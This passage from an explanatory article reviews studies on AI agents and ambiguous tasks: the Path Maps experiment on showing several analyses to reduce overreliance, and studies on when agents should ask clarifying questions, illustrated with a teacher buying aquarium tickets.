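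Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine analyses for the other. The single analysis always had the highest or the lowest of the nine results. Participants marked what they believed before and after seeing the results, so the team could measure how far a result had moved them. The measure is called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

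Suppose someone believes an effect has a strength of 2, sees an analysis that puts it at 10, and revises their estimate to 8. The weight of advice is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. It would be 0 if they had ignored the analysis and 1 if they had adopted its result. If they had seen several results, the highest being 10, and revised their estimate only to 4, the weight on the extreme result would be 2 / 8 = 0.25. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count a heavy weight on an extreme result as overreliance, because other reasonable analyses disagree with it.

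They had registered seven predictions before the experiment. The table shows how much each measure changed when people saw several analyses instead of one.

| Prediction | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Final belief closer to the middle result (in standard deviations) | 0.95 closer | 0.10 to 1.78 closer |
| Wider range of answers considered plausible (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
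| Longer review | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 seconds |
| Task seems more complex (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Presentation seems more complex (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| More productive mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

With a drop of 0.28, the person in the example would end about 2.2 points further from the extreme result. This benefit required more than two minutes of extra reading, and the task felt harder.

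The results gave very little support to the prediction about uncertainty. People who saw reasonable analyses contradict one another barely widened the range of answers they considered plausible. Their comments suggest this was because, although some became less certain, others settled on the middle result or tried to work out which analysis was correct. The display made people less likely to accept an extreme answer, but it didn't reliably lead them to recognize that the question was still open.

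The reduction in overreliance would probably be smaller in practice, because an agent that ran one analysis would often get a result nearer the middle, leaving less overreliance to prevent. The team also excluded some outlying values of the main measure, although their registered plan did not include this step.

A more serious gap is that none of the participants were in the teacher's position. The teacher knows where the children live, and that determines which price is right. The participants knew nothing comparable about monkeys, so the experiment couldn't test whether people use a path map to find the result that fits their own circumstances. They also had no stake in the answer and took part in only one session.

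People seem to need help thinking of alternatives. When the team asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. One said they might try other approaches but couldn't think of any offhand. About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses.

### Three paths or nine

People who saw nine analyses put slightly less weight on extreme results than people who saw three (by 0.08), took about 26 seconds longer, and reported slightly less productive mental effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that showing three may be a good compromise. That may be right, but each group had only 24 people and the plausible range for each difference includes zero, so nine analyses could be noticeably better than three or no better at all.

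The three results shown were the lowest, middle and highest, not a random sample. An agent can find those only by running all the analyses first, so showing just three gives the user less to read without reducing the agent's work. The team didn't measure the extra computing, which could be considerable for a long task.

### Ask first or show later?

Asking the user can avoid all this work. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a coding system that separates spotting missing information from writing the code. The system solved 69.4% of tasks with details removed, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent, and it asked fewer questions on simple tasks. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found that interaction improved models' performance on incomplete coding tasks by up to 74%. But the models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, so they might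 ask at the wrong times if the decision is left to them.

The best time for an agent to ask for missing information depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the run. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three tries in 40% of cases. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as with complete instructions. Supplying it halfway through raised the rate only to 44%, and by 70% of the way through it no longer helped. Supplying missing details about the input, such as which data to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

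Late information can still help, though. In a set of code-repair tasks, giving the agent the goal 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. In a third set, of office tasks, timing made no clear difference.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models, all since superseded, decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the run. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

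These results favour asking early, but they come from tests in which a simulated user had the missing detail ready and lost nothing by being interrupted. Real people may not know what they want until they see the options. In the study with the Seattle Aquarium task, several people changed their request after seeing a result, for instance by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. They also said they wanted the agent to ask more questions, and two wanted the questions grouped into one interruption.

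None of these studies uses the same task to compare asking people questions beforehand, showing them the agent's choices during the task and showing them alternatives afterwards. Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with no help, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several results with one, and Gulati and colleagues varied when the agent got an answer, but their study involved no people. So any ranking of the three approaches has to be based on how much each would burden the user.

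| When | What the teacher gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A question about where the children live | The agent may not know that it matters until it reaches the price list |
| During the run | A note that the agent is using residents' prices | The teacher has to be watching |
| After the run | Both prices | The agent does extra work, and it may be too late to undo a purchase |

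Suppose a question takes 20 seconds of the user's time, including the interruption, and a wrong guess takes five minutes to fix. Asking saves time if the agent would guess wrongly more than once in 15 times. If the agent buys tickets that the aquarium won't refund, and a wrong guess takes two hours to sort out, asking saves time if the agent would guess wrongly more than once in 360 times. But if both prices are already on the screen, and the user needs five seconds to read them and ten more to switch, showing them always takes less time than asking.

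For the teacher, the best design is probably for the agent to look up both prices without interrupting, show them together, and ask which one applies before it buys anything. With more complicated choices, asking questions can take less time than showing alternatives. People spent an extra 138 seconds reading several analyses, which is enough time to answer nearly seven 20-second questions.

All three approaches work only if the software identifies the choices it has made. In the Path Maps experiment, expert analysts had worked out the alternatives in advance. An agent that drew its own map might fail to identify residency as a factor in the price and leave it out. The teacher might then see prices for weekdays, weekends, mornings and afternoons, all for residents, and reasonably conclude that the agent had covered everything.
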